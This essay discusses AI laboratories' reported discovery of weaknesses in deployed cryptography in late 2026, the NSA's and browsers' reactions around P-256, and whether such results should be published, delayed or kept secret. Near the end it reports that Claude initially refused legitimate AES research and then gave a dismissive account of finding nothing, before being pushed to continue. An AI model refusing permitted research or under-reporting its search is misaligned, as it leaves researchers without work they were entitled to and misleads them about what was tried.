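An attack that breaks a smaller curve could still be impractical against a larger one. The best known attack on a well-chosen curve takes a number of operations equal to about the square root of the number of points. This gives P-256 a security level of about 128 bits and P-384 about 192. If a new attack halved both levels, an attacker performing a trillion operations a second would need about seven months to break a P-256 key and 2.5 billion years to break a P-384 key. The NSA could then sensibly recommend P-384 even though the same attack worked on both curves.

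Ryan Hurst, who has worked on many such changes, was less convinced. He points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) that earlier NSA guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA with at least 3072 bits, so he would have expected the same choices in this advisory with or without a new attack. His explanation is that AI is getting better at mathematics and the government knows it is slow to replace anything. Federal agencies had until December 2009 to adopt DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to domain name records, and nearly 17 years later some federal domains were still unsigned.

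Nadim Kobeissi, who runs the consultancy Symbolic Software, similarly pointed out that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its recommended list in 2015, so the curve's absence from the list in 2026 was weak evidence of a break.

Hurst and Kobeissi have the better argument on the text alone. The NSA would have written the same list anyway, so we can't infer much from it about what the agency had just learned. Valsorda's evidence of haste is stronger. The NSA had long resisted hybrid schemes, which combine an older method with a post-quantum one so that an eavesdropper has to break both, but it now explicitly allowed them, including a widely available one that pairs Curve25519 with ML-KEM. That hybrid remains secure if the curve is broken, provided ML-KEM holds. The decision to allow hybrids suggests that the NSA cared more about speed than about its usual preferences, but it doesn't show which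 older algorithm the agency was worried about.

The public texts also allowed other readings. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports that Carter thought either a laboratory had found a faster way to factor integers or compute discrete logarithms on ordinary computers, or the lattice papers had alarmed the NSA.

On 3 December Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken and other things were safe for now. He didn't know the details, and he noted that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people do. They may call a scheme broken if an attack lowers its security level from 128 bits to 110, even though a machine doing a trillion operations a second would still need some 40 trillion years to do 2¹¹⁰ of them. His post is better evidence about the target than the NSA's list because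 his source may have known, but it is still a secondhand report and the source is unnamed.

### Chrome and Firefox leave P-256

The browser makers acted next. When someone visits a website, the site presents a web certificate, which is a statement, signed by a company called a certificate authority (CA), that a certain public key belongs to the site. (This is a narrower meaning of "certificate" than the one used so far.) The CA's key may itself be signed with another key, and so on up to a root key that the browser already trusts.

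On 3 December the Chrome security team announced in Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that the browser would stop trusting CA keys on P-256 from 15 March 2027. Visitors to an affected site will then see a full-page warning. Hurst (2026) found in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that about one in four unexpired web certificates has a P-256 key above it in its chain. Nearly all of these certificates will expire before the deadline, so most sites will get a suitable replacement at an ordinary renewal, but the CAs have to prepare new keys first.

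The rule doesn't yet cover a site's own key. An attacker who worked out one site's private key could impersonate that site, while one who worked out a CA's key could issue false certificates for other sites too. Creating new CA keys isn't enough to prevent this, because a forger can use an old key as long as a browser still accepts it, even against sites that have switched to a new one. Chrome therefore set a date for rejecting the old keys.

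Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also began to move away from P-256 but set no date. CNA reports that Mozilla had no inside information about the discoveries. Its decision therefore shows that its engineers took the public warnings seriously, but it isn't further evidence that P-256 is weak. In the same article, Kobeissi says the browser makers' moves don't indicate that they believe "there's a practical break of P-256 today".

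Google's decision is harder to interpret. The company already had a reason to distrust 256-bit curves, since its researchers had estimated in March that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break one. But the deadline is only 102 days after the announcement, and hardly anyone expects such a quantum computer by then. Google gave "increased urgency" as its reason and mentioned "emerging attacks" without describing any. It may have known about the weakness, or may have decided to follow the NSA's list quickly.

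Even if P-256 is weak, the danger depends on what an attacker needs besides the public key. int08h describes some possibilities. If the attack needs many signatures from one device, changing the key often could help. If it needs an enormous table computed once for the whole curve, changing keys on that curve would not help, because the same table would work on the new keys. The worst case would be an attack that needs only the public key and also works on Curve25519.

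### The theory that the NSA already knew

In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, published on 4 December, Wang (2026) speculates that the NSA had known for at least a decade about an expensive but feasible attack on 256-bit curves, and spoke up only because AI had found it too.

The argument starts from the NSA's 2015 list of approved algorithms, which required 192-bit security for elliptic curves but accepted 128-bit security for RSA. If the agency had only wanted a wider margin of safety, one would expect it to have raised both requirements. That same year, it advised suppliers who hadn't yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so. Wang also asks how the NSA could trust P-384 so soon after hearing of a surprising attack, since attacks usually improve.

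Each of these facts has an ordinary explanation. In 2015 the NSA publicly told suppliers to save their money for post-quantum algorithms, and said it had brought RSA back because old systems were lasting longer than planned. Wang finds the quantum explanation weak because no quantum computer capable of breaking encryption was then in sight, but agencies that protect secrets for decades have to plan far ahead. Perhaps the NSA now accepts P-384 because many operators have nothing better ready.

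Whitehouse's remark that the discovery is new also counts against the theory, but only slightly, because an agency keeping a secret might say the same. The theory requires that a feasible attack on P-256 exists and that the NSA had it in 2015, and nobody has publicly shown either. Still, the idea isn't absurd, because intelligence agencies have been years ahead of the public before, as GCHQ was with public-key encryption.

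### The laboratories' statement of 5 December

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that each company had discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. Because the mathematics is at fault and no programmer made a mistake, the weaknesses are as old as the methods. Both companies promptly reported them to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect the post-quantum standards, and posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said these were the discoveries the government had referred to on 2 December, which ruled out Carter's second explanation.

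The companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are adding safeguards meant to stop both commercial and internal models from helping people develop attacks on widely used cryptography. They have not named the algorithms or disclosed the methods or exact dates of discovery. They did not announce a halt to their research, and wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities so that defenders have time to act.

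| Claim | Standing in early December 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI found weaknesses in cryptography in use | Confirmed | OpenAI and Anthropic; ONCD, NSA, and CISA |
| They are separate from the lattice papers | Confirmed by the finders | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| They leave the post-quantum standards unaffected | Confirmed by the finders | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| They affect P-256 | Inferred, with secondhand support | Valsorda; Schneier's unnamed source |
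| They leave RSA unaffected | Reported, not confirmed | Wang, citing the *Financial Times* |
| Someone can break a P-256 key in practice | No public evidence | None |
| The NSA knew by 2015 | Speculation | Wang |

Even the reassurances help people trying to identify the target. Guillemet's three rumours concerned factoring, elliptic curves and lattices. The companies' statement rules out the post-quantum lattice standards, and if the *Financial Times* is right about RSA, only elliptic curves remain. The same process of elimination found the factor of 3233 in five answers, but it is less reliable here because the real target may not be among the three rumoured ones, and because Prince, who had been briefed, told people to worry about RSA as well.

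### The costs and results of a partial warning

The most harmful confusion was over whether to adopt ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The secret weaknesses are a reason to adopt them quickly, but the lattice papers seemed to be a reason to avoid them. A company that had heard only about the lattices might have postponed its migration and kept the older cryptography that the NSA wanted replaced. In the article by The Free Press Journal, Daniele Micciancio of CIRG warns against stopping the migration, because RSA and other older methods take far fewer quantum resources to break.

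The professional press mixed up the findings too. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* presents the lattice research as one of the advances behind the NSA's warning. It also quotes a security executive who thought that a rumour about AI cracking 2048-bit RSA had prompted the advisory. The advisory attributed the concern to disclosures from AI companies, but these companies were silent until 5 December, so readers could connect the advisory only with the lattice papers and the rumours.

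People also made up results when they lacked information. On 4 December the investor Martin Shkreli pretended that someone had proved P = BQP, which would mean that ordinary computers could efficiently solve every yes-or-no problem that quantum computers can. Shor's algorithm would then have an efficient counterpart on ordinary machines. Chen publicly denied that such a proof existed. Denying false rumours creates a problem for a laboratory, because people will notice when it declines to deny one.

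Some cryptocurrency owners may have responded to the warnings. Bitcoin signatures use a 256-bit curve, though not P-256. Hours after the warnings, four Bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since the network's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer types of address. These generally publish only a hash of the public key until the owner spends the money, so an attacker has less time to work on the key. The timing suggests that the warnings prompted the transfers but doesn't prove it.

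If the common inference about P-256 is correct, attackers have also benefited, because they now know roughly where to look and that a search there can succeed. They would have learned less from Prince's broader advice to treat both RSA and elliptic curves as suspect, but defenders would have found it harder to decide what to replace first.

Despite these drawbacks, the warnings produced quick results. Chrome has a firm date for rejecting P-256 CA keys. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to migrate their own systems several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. Operators can also act without knowing the target. Valsorda and Hurst disagreed about what the NSA had learned, but both recommended moving to hybrid key agreement with ML-KEM now.

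Outsiders still don't know how quickly they need to replace vulnerable cryptography. The two companies that found the weaknesses plan to finish doing so by mid-2027. The National Cyber Security Centre, whose officials have also confirmed the discovery, kept its existing timetable, under which organisations with critical systems or high-value data should complete their most important work by 1 January 2031. The companies may be more cautious because they are unusually attractive targets, or because they have a clearer idea of how quickly the attacks could improve. They are also withholding the dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't tell whether the public went unwarned for weeks or months.

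## Should a dangerous result be published, delayed or kept secret?

When Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES in July 2026, it asked how researchers should react if an AI found a weakness that immediately endangered systems in use. HAWK was an easy case because nobody used the scheme yet. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had each found weaknesses in cryptography that people use, and experts still disagreed about how to handle them. Much of the dispute is about how long a method will stay secret and how long the repairs will take.

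### Warn the companies, then publish

A reader asked Lance Fortnow what someone should do with a fast algorithm that proved P = NP. In *Should you reveal a P = NP algorithm?* (Computational Complexity, 2014), Fortnow advised warning the internet companies so that they could change their systems, and then publishing. He thought the benefits, such as new cures for diseases, would greatly outweigh the harm. He also argued that if one person can find an algorithm, others can too, and that no government could hide it once it was out. Since nobody would believe the claim without a demonstration, he suggested that the discoverer prove it by giving Google its own private keys.

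Publication also helps defenders estimate how much time they have. In 1999 someone asked a cryptography mailing list whether to publish a method that would let quantum computers solve the hardest problems in NP. Gilmore (1999) replied "Certainly" in *Re: quantum cryptanalysis*, reasoning that people would then watch the progress of quantum computers, as they already watched that of ordinary chips, to judge when to retire an algorithm.

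An anonymous reply in the same discussion added that it seems hard to profit from a break while keeping it secret. *RSA Security*, an earlier post on the cypherpunks mailing list, describes a way to do it. Someone who finds a fast factoring method secretly charges a government or a company for each key, and the customers check the factors without seeing the method. The owner of an answer-only AI that gave out only certificates would be in the same position. With each sale, one more customer would learn that someone can factor large numbers, which supports the anonymous writer's point. An intelligence agency doesn't have this problem, because it can use the method without selling anything.

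Fortnow compared his warning to the one about Heartbleed, a bug in a widely used encryption library that had become public ten days earlier. Companies could fix Heartbleed by installing an update and replacing their keys, but they would have had no update to install against a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. In 2014 there weren't even any post-quantum standards. With only a short warning before publication, most companies would have known about the danger but could have done little about it.

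A commenter raised a different objection, citing Serge Humpich, who found a flaw in the French bank card system. He had factored the RSA number the cards relied on, which had fewer than 100 digits. The banks didn't believe him, so he used a forged card to buy a metro ticket, and ended up in court. A large AI laboratory has less to fear from prosecutors than Humpich did, but a lone researcher might reasonably want legal protection before sending Google its own private keys.

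The argument that a result's benefits justify publishing it applies to fewer results than it seems to. In Computational Complexity's *Silicon Valley Ethics* (2020), Fortnow discusses a television comedy in which an AI finds a fast way to compute discrete logarithms, and the characters wreck their own product so that nobody can extract the method. Fortnow would accept broken encryption in exchange for a cure for cancer. But as one commenter points out, the discrete logarithm problem isn't known to be among the hardest in NP, so a fast method for it wouldn't be expected to solve those problems too. An attack on elliptic curves would break encryption without providing a cure for cancer. The case for publishing such an attack depends much more on whether other people will soon find it anyway.

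### How long cryptographic secrets have lasted

GCHQ's work on public-key encryption gives some idea of how long an organization can stay ahead by keeping a result secret. Clifford Cocks found a version of RSA there in 1973, and his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a method for agreeing on keys in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same kind of key agreement in 1976, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman invented RSA in 1977, so GCHQ was ahead by about two years in one case and four in the other. GCHQ kept its work secret until December 1997, but that didn't stop academics in California and Massachusetts from having the same ideas.

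These were inventions for protecting messages. Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers, is a closer parallel to the results at issue in 2026, and it stayed secret much longer.

The technique follows the difference between two messages through a cipher. With the one-time pad key 0110 used earlier, 1011 becomes 1101. If someone wrongly reused the key for 1001, the result would be 1111. The two messages differ only in the third bit, and so do their encrypted forms, because the key flips the same bits in both. An attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key. A real cipher has steps that scramble the difference, but some differences survive more often than they would by chance, and the attacker can use those patterns to work out parts of the key.

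IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose the tables in DES to resist it. After talking to the NSA, which also knew of the attack, they kept their reasons secret because it would work on many other ciphers. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990. In 1994 Coppersmith, who had worked on DES, confirmed that IBM had already known about it.

The designers of DES kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about 16 years, with mixed results. DES users were protected because the designers had built the cipher to resist the attack. Designers who didn't know about the attack had no reason to defend against it, and the Japanese cipher FEAL, published in 1987, turned out to be very weak against it.

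Large organisations can keep even bigger secrets. About 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the centre of British codebreaking in the Second World War, yet the public learned little about their success against the German Enigma machine until the 1970s. For a mathematical secret, independent discovery by outsiders is a more serious threat than a leak.

AI seems to make rediscovery faster. In the podcast episode *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2026), Peikert, a lattice cryptographer, describes three papers that appeared within about three days of each other. All three used the same basic technique to reduce the number of steps provably needed by the fastest known method for finding the shortest vector in an n-dimensional lattice, from about 2ⁿ to roughly 2^(0.7n). The previous record had stood for 11 years. Some of the papers credited AI, and Peikert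 thinks it was clearly the "force multiplier". The result doesn't weaken lattice cryptography, because designers already assume faster methods that work in practice without a proof. But it shows that the time taken to discover a result can be a very poor guide to how soon someone else will find it.

### A simple model of rediscovery

Suppose that rediscovery takes four years on average, as it did between Cocks and RSA, and is equally likely in every month that the secret has lasted. The chance that someone else has found the method within t years is then

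1 − e^(−t/4),

where e is about 2.718. Over six months this comes to 12%. Over a ten-year migration it comes to 92%. The chance passes one half after about two years and nine months.

The table shows how the answer changes with the average.

| Average time to rediscovery | Within 6 months | Within 2 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 years | 3% | 12% | 46% |
| 4 years | 12% | 39% | 92% |
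| 1 year | 39% | 86% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 months | 86% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If others take four years on average to rediscover a method, a laboratory can keep it secret for six months while it briefs the most important users, and probably no one else will find it in that time. But the laboratory can't expect the secret to last until everyone has migrated. If AI cuts the average to three months, someone else will probably find the method before the six months are over.

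The average time to rediscovery depends on how many people are looking. If one rival team would take four years on average, the first of four equally good teams working independently would succeed in an average of one year. A laboratory that uses a new model to find a weakness should therefore ask how soon others will have equally good models, which matters more than how long people failed without them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which made their discoveries separately, note that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research.

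The assumption that every month is equally risky is probably wrong. If rediscovery took four years on average, the chance of even one within three days would be about 0.2%, yet there were two in the shortest-vector case. Discoveries tend to cluster when a new tool reaches many people at once. For a result found with such a tool, the risk is likely to be highest in the first weeks and months, so short delays are less safe than the table suggests. If the search requires rare data or an unusually expensive model, the risk might instead start low and rise as costs fall.

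The model also leaves out theft and leaks, and it treats every rediscovery as equally bad, although many finders would be academics who warn the defenders. If one in ten finders would misuse the method, the average wait for a hostile finder is 40 years instead of four, and the chance of one within ten years is 22%. Nobody has good data on the share of finders who would be hostile, and those finders are the least likely to disclose what they found.

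### Messages recorded before the repair

A ten-year migration isn't an especially pessimistic assumption. AI Frontiers cites a NIST estimate that new algorithms have taken 10 to 20 years to come into general use. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Hardware is one reason for the delay. A device usually checks that its software is genuine with a key or procedure built in during manufacture. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA warns such protections may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A factory that installs a controller today and expects it to run for 20 years may have to rely on the same protection for that whole time.

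Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed protects encryption less well than it protects ordinary software. Once everyone has patched a software bug, an attacker who hasn't already exploited it gains little from learning about it. But someone who learns how to break an old encryption scheme can still read any messages recorded before the scheme was replaced. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting traffic to decrypt later.

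Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, expressed the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years that migration will take, and z the number of years until an attacker can break the old scheme. Some data will be exposed if

x + y > z.

Suppose medical records must stay secret for 10 years, the hospital needs 10 years to migrate, and attackers will have a working method in 15. Since 10 + 10 is more than 15, the hospital is already too late to protect every record. Records sent in the first five years will no longer need to be secret by year 15, but those sent between years 5 and 10 still will. If the hospital migrated in five years, no record would be exposed.

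Mosca had quantum computers in mind, and people can watch those being built, but they would get no such warning of a secret mathematical attack. z is zero for someone who already has the attack, so no migration is fast enough to protect everything from them, while for everyone else z depends on when they rediscover it. The hospital's last vulnerable records will stay secret as long as they should only if no one hostile gets the method for 20 years. If rediscovery takes four years on average and everyone who rediscovers the method is hostile, the chance of that is less than 1%.

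For signatures, x is close to zero, so the migration only has to finish before attackers are ready. A long delay in publishing the method can therefore fully protect a signature scheme but only partly protect encryption.

The cost of using an attack also limits what an eavesdropper can read. Modern web connections normally agree on a fresh key each time, so reading a million recorded connections would usually require running the attack a million times. At $10,000 a run, that would cost $10 billion. The eavesdropper would start with the messages of diplomats and executives, and would probably never decrypt most people's shopping. If the attack became cheap, cost would no longer protect those people.

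### Name the algorithm and withhold the method

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, favours keeping the method secret but naming the affected algorithms and saying how much security they have lost. A company told that a certain curve's security had fallen from 128 bits to 90 would know what to replace and roughly how urgently, without needing to know how the attack worked. The American agencies disclosed less than that on 2 December 2026, and thezvi records that Buterin criticised their communications the same evening.

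A rough calculation shows what this policy could achieve. One unit is the damage attackers would do in a year if they had the method and no vulnerable systems had been replaced. The calculation assumes that people replace these systems at a steady pace over ten years after a public warning, and replace none without a warning. It also assumes that anyone who finds the method uses it without revealing it. The table gives the expected damage over ten years.

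| Policy | 4-year average, all finders hostile | 1-year average, all finders hostile | 4-year average, one finder in ten hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything at once | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Name the target, withhold the method | 2.5 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| Say nothing | 6.3 | 9.0 | 1.2 |

Naming the target does best in every column. Silence is worse than full publication when all finders are hostile, because defenders don't know they need the time that the delay gives them. The harm from silence also continues after ten years, when the replacement would be complete under either of the other policies.

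Naming the target in a warning can help other people find the method. If the warning cut the average time to find it from four years to one, the damage with only hostile finders would rise from 2.5 to 4.1 units, still below the 6.3 for silence. If only one finder in ten is hostile, the same change would raise the damage from 0.4 to 1.3, slightly more than the damage from silence over the same ten years. The choice between a precise warning and silence therefore depends on how much the warning helps searchers and how many of them are hostile. A precise warning adds little risk if several laboratories can already find the weakness, but if only an exceptional model could find it, it may be wise to warn more vaguely or to give people other reasons to migrate.

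Full publication could frighten people into migrating faster, because a working attack is harder to ignore than an official notice. If it cut the migration from ten years to five, the damage from publishing at once would fall to 2.5 units, about the same as from naming the target. This would give some support to Gidney's case for openness, which was prompted by an outsider rebuilding the circuits in two months. But people would have to replace hardware twice as fast, and the damage in the meantime would fall mainly on those who couldn't.

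Published methods also improve quickly. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the closest vector problem, which asks for the lattice point nearest to a given point. The proof showed that even finding a lattice point whose distance is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the minimum, in n dimensions, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Peikert said on Security Cryptography Whatever that other people prompted AI models to strengthen the proof and within days had raised the exponent from 1/400 to almost 1/2. In 1,024 dimensions, that raises the factor from 1.02 to nearly 32. This was good news for defenders, since it suggests that lattice problems are hard. But people could improve a published attack just as fast, before anyone had replaced the scheme it targets.

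Openness helps when the claim is wrong. The same podcast discusses a draft that claimed a fast quantum attack on a problem closely tied to lattices. The draft alarmed cryptographers for about a week, until others found serious errors in the proof. If a laboratory had kept the draft secret and announced only that lattices were broken, outsiders couldn't have found the errors, and many companies might have abandoned sound schemes.

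Even a correct announcement can mislead if it reduces the loss of security to one number. For example, the speedups quoted for the seven-round AES attack differ widely. A useful warning would state the resources needed for the whole attack, including data, at the key sizes in use.

Delaying an announcement also does harm. Knodel wished everyone had waited for Anthropic's lattice papers instead of speculating. That was sensible advice for commentators, but people with money at stake didn't know when the papers would come out. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft of the research, asking why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure cryptocurrency owners. Anthropic could have answered the owners' urgent question with a short statement that the attack was slower than existing ones at real key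 sizes, which would have revealed nothing useful to an attacker.

### The review scheme of 1981

OpenAI and Anthropic consulted the US government about what to disclose and when. The government had tried something similar with academics. In the late 1970s the NSA feared that open research would expose weaknesses in the foreign ciphers it was reading, or help other countries build stronger ones. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, asked universities for a way to protect such information, and the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group.

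In 1981 the group proposed a voluntary system. Authors would send the NSA their papers on cryptography before publication, and the agency could ask for changes. A small committee would advise on disagreements, but authors could still publish against its advice. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented and argued that the restraints were unnecessary. In 1978 the government had imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device he had invented, and had then withdrawn the order.

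Some researchers submitted papers voluntarily, but the practice faded as public research in cryptography grew. The scheme shows that scientists will cooperate to some extent without the threat of punishment. It is weaker evidence of how they would behave in a crisis, because it never had to deal with a practical attack on a widely used cipher.

A similar agreement might work better with AI laboratories, because they are far fewer than academics and already share information with the government. But it would bind only those who signed it. It would also give the NSA, which both protects American communications and reads foreign ones, a say in how long a useful weakness stayed secret. The history of DES is a reason to take this conflict of interest seriously, because the agency helped strengthen the cipher against differential cryptanalysis but also persuaded IBM that a 56-bit key was long enough.

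### Keep searching, and report the failures

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports coordinated disclosure when a result threatens systems in use, but she opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, and that adversaries could make similar ones. Her company, Duality Technologies, sells products for computing on encrypted data, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography. That interest doesn't count against the argument itself, which the two AI companies also cite.

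Others add that cryptographic schemes can earn trust only by surviving attacks. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan says that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography. Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought in July that the timing could hardly be better. Organisations are already replacing RSA and elliptic curves, so a weakness found now, such as the one in HAWK, can still change what they adopt. This advantage would disappear if AI broke all the alternatives too.

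A search creates the capability it is meant to guard against, which is a difficulty for Goldwasser's position. Adversaries may eventually find the same attack themselves, but until then they could steal it from the laboratory. Suppose that a laboratory and a hostile agency would each take four years on average to find an attack. If the laboratory stops looking, the agency still has a 39% chance of finding it within two years. But if the laboratory finds it first and the agency steals it within a month, the search has helped the agency. The case for continuing is therefore strongest where the laboratory can protect what it finds and defenders will act on a warning, and weaker where nobody can replace the vulnerable scheme.

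Peikert wants laboratories to report failed attacks as well as successful ones, and CIRG recommended the same. Defenders choosing between two schemes would want to know if an AI had spent $1 million attacking each and made progress on only one. If laboratories published only the successes, defenders would know which schemes were broken but have no evidence about the rest.

But an AI system may fail to break a scheme because the search was inadequate, even if the scheme is weak. Claude at first refused to work on AES, insisting that nobody could improve the known attacks. After its early runs it reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". The researcher running the project told it to look for new ideas, and over the following days gave it little more than encouragement. It then found the fingerprint behind the improved attack on seven rounds. A report written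 after the early runs would have been honest but misleading. To make such reports useful, laboratories would have to state which model they used, how long it ran, what it tried, and how hard people pushed it to continue.

Regular reports could also reveal what a laboratory is hiding. If it tests the same 20 schemes every three months and one report covers only 19, readers will suspect the missing one. The laboratory could leave out a few schemes at random each time so that readers could infer much less from a gap, but defenders would then get less reassurance from the reports.

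### Limits on questions, answers and readers

The operators of an answer-only AI can restrict what people ask, how much the AI returns, or who reads its answers. Each restriction leaves a different group of people with the capability.

| Limit | What it would have prevented | Who could still have the capability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, such as a ban on attacking ciphers | Claude's attacks on HAWK and AES | Anyone else who looks for the attack | Dangerous results can come from harmless questions |
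| Answers, such as 20 verdicts in total | The release of a factoring program or a private key | Whoever can change the limit or question the AI again | Even one verdict can start a search elsewhere |
| Readers, such as a small cleared team | Public access to the attacks found in late 2026 | The laboratory, any government it tells, and thieves | Nobody outside can check how they use it |

A ban on questions prevents the most harm if it works, because nobody ends up with the attack. But it would also have kept Claude from warning HAWK's designers, though Hengyi Luo's weaker attack shows that someone else would probably have warned them. Like OpenAI's list of sensitive fields, the ban would let through results that look harmless but later help an attacker.

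An AI with a limit on its answers may still work out a dangerous result, and whoever controls the AI can remove the limit and ask again. The limit therefore protects the public only to the extent that the owner keeps the AI secure.

Of the three options, only sharing the result with a restricted group lets someone use all of it for defence. Specialists can check the attack, estimate its cost and look for schemes that resist it. The group needs enough people to do this work, but each additional member makes a leak more likely. Suppose each member has a 1 in 200 chance each year of leaking the method or having it stolen. With 20 members, the chance of at least one loss is about 10% in a year and 63% in ten years. Bletchley Park did far better, but it worked under wartime discipline and didn't store its secrets on computers connected to the internet.

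States have lost such secrets before. Someone stole EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. A month later, attackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. Microsoft had released a patch in March that protected the computers that installed it. If the stolen secret had been a practical attack on a common elliptic curve, there would have been no comparable patch, and the thieves could also have read years of recorded messages.

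A secret result can be dangerous even if it never leaks, because its holder may use it. AI Frontiers writes that intelligence agencies have tended to keep quiet about broken algorithms they discover, and that a laboratory which broke public-key encryption might be sworn to secrecy. An agency could then read the messages of journalists, opposition politicians and foreign companies, who would have no reason to change their encryption. A laboratory would also be tempted to read its competitors' messages or take cryptocurrency from dormant accounts.

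A fixed deadline for disclosure would limit this power. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software bugs, normally gives a company 90 days to repair a bug before publishing the details. If it takes four years on average for someone else to find a secret method, the chance of that happening within 90 days is only about 6%, so 90 days would be a reasonable limit on how long a laboratory may wait before naming a weak algorithm. It would be far too short a delay for publishing the attack, because most systems that depend on the algorithm would still be using it.
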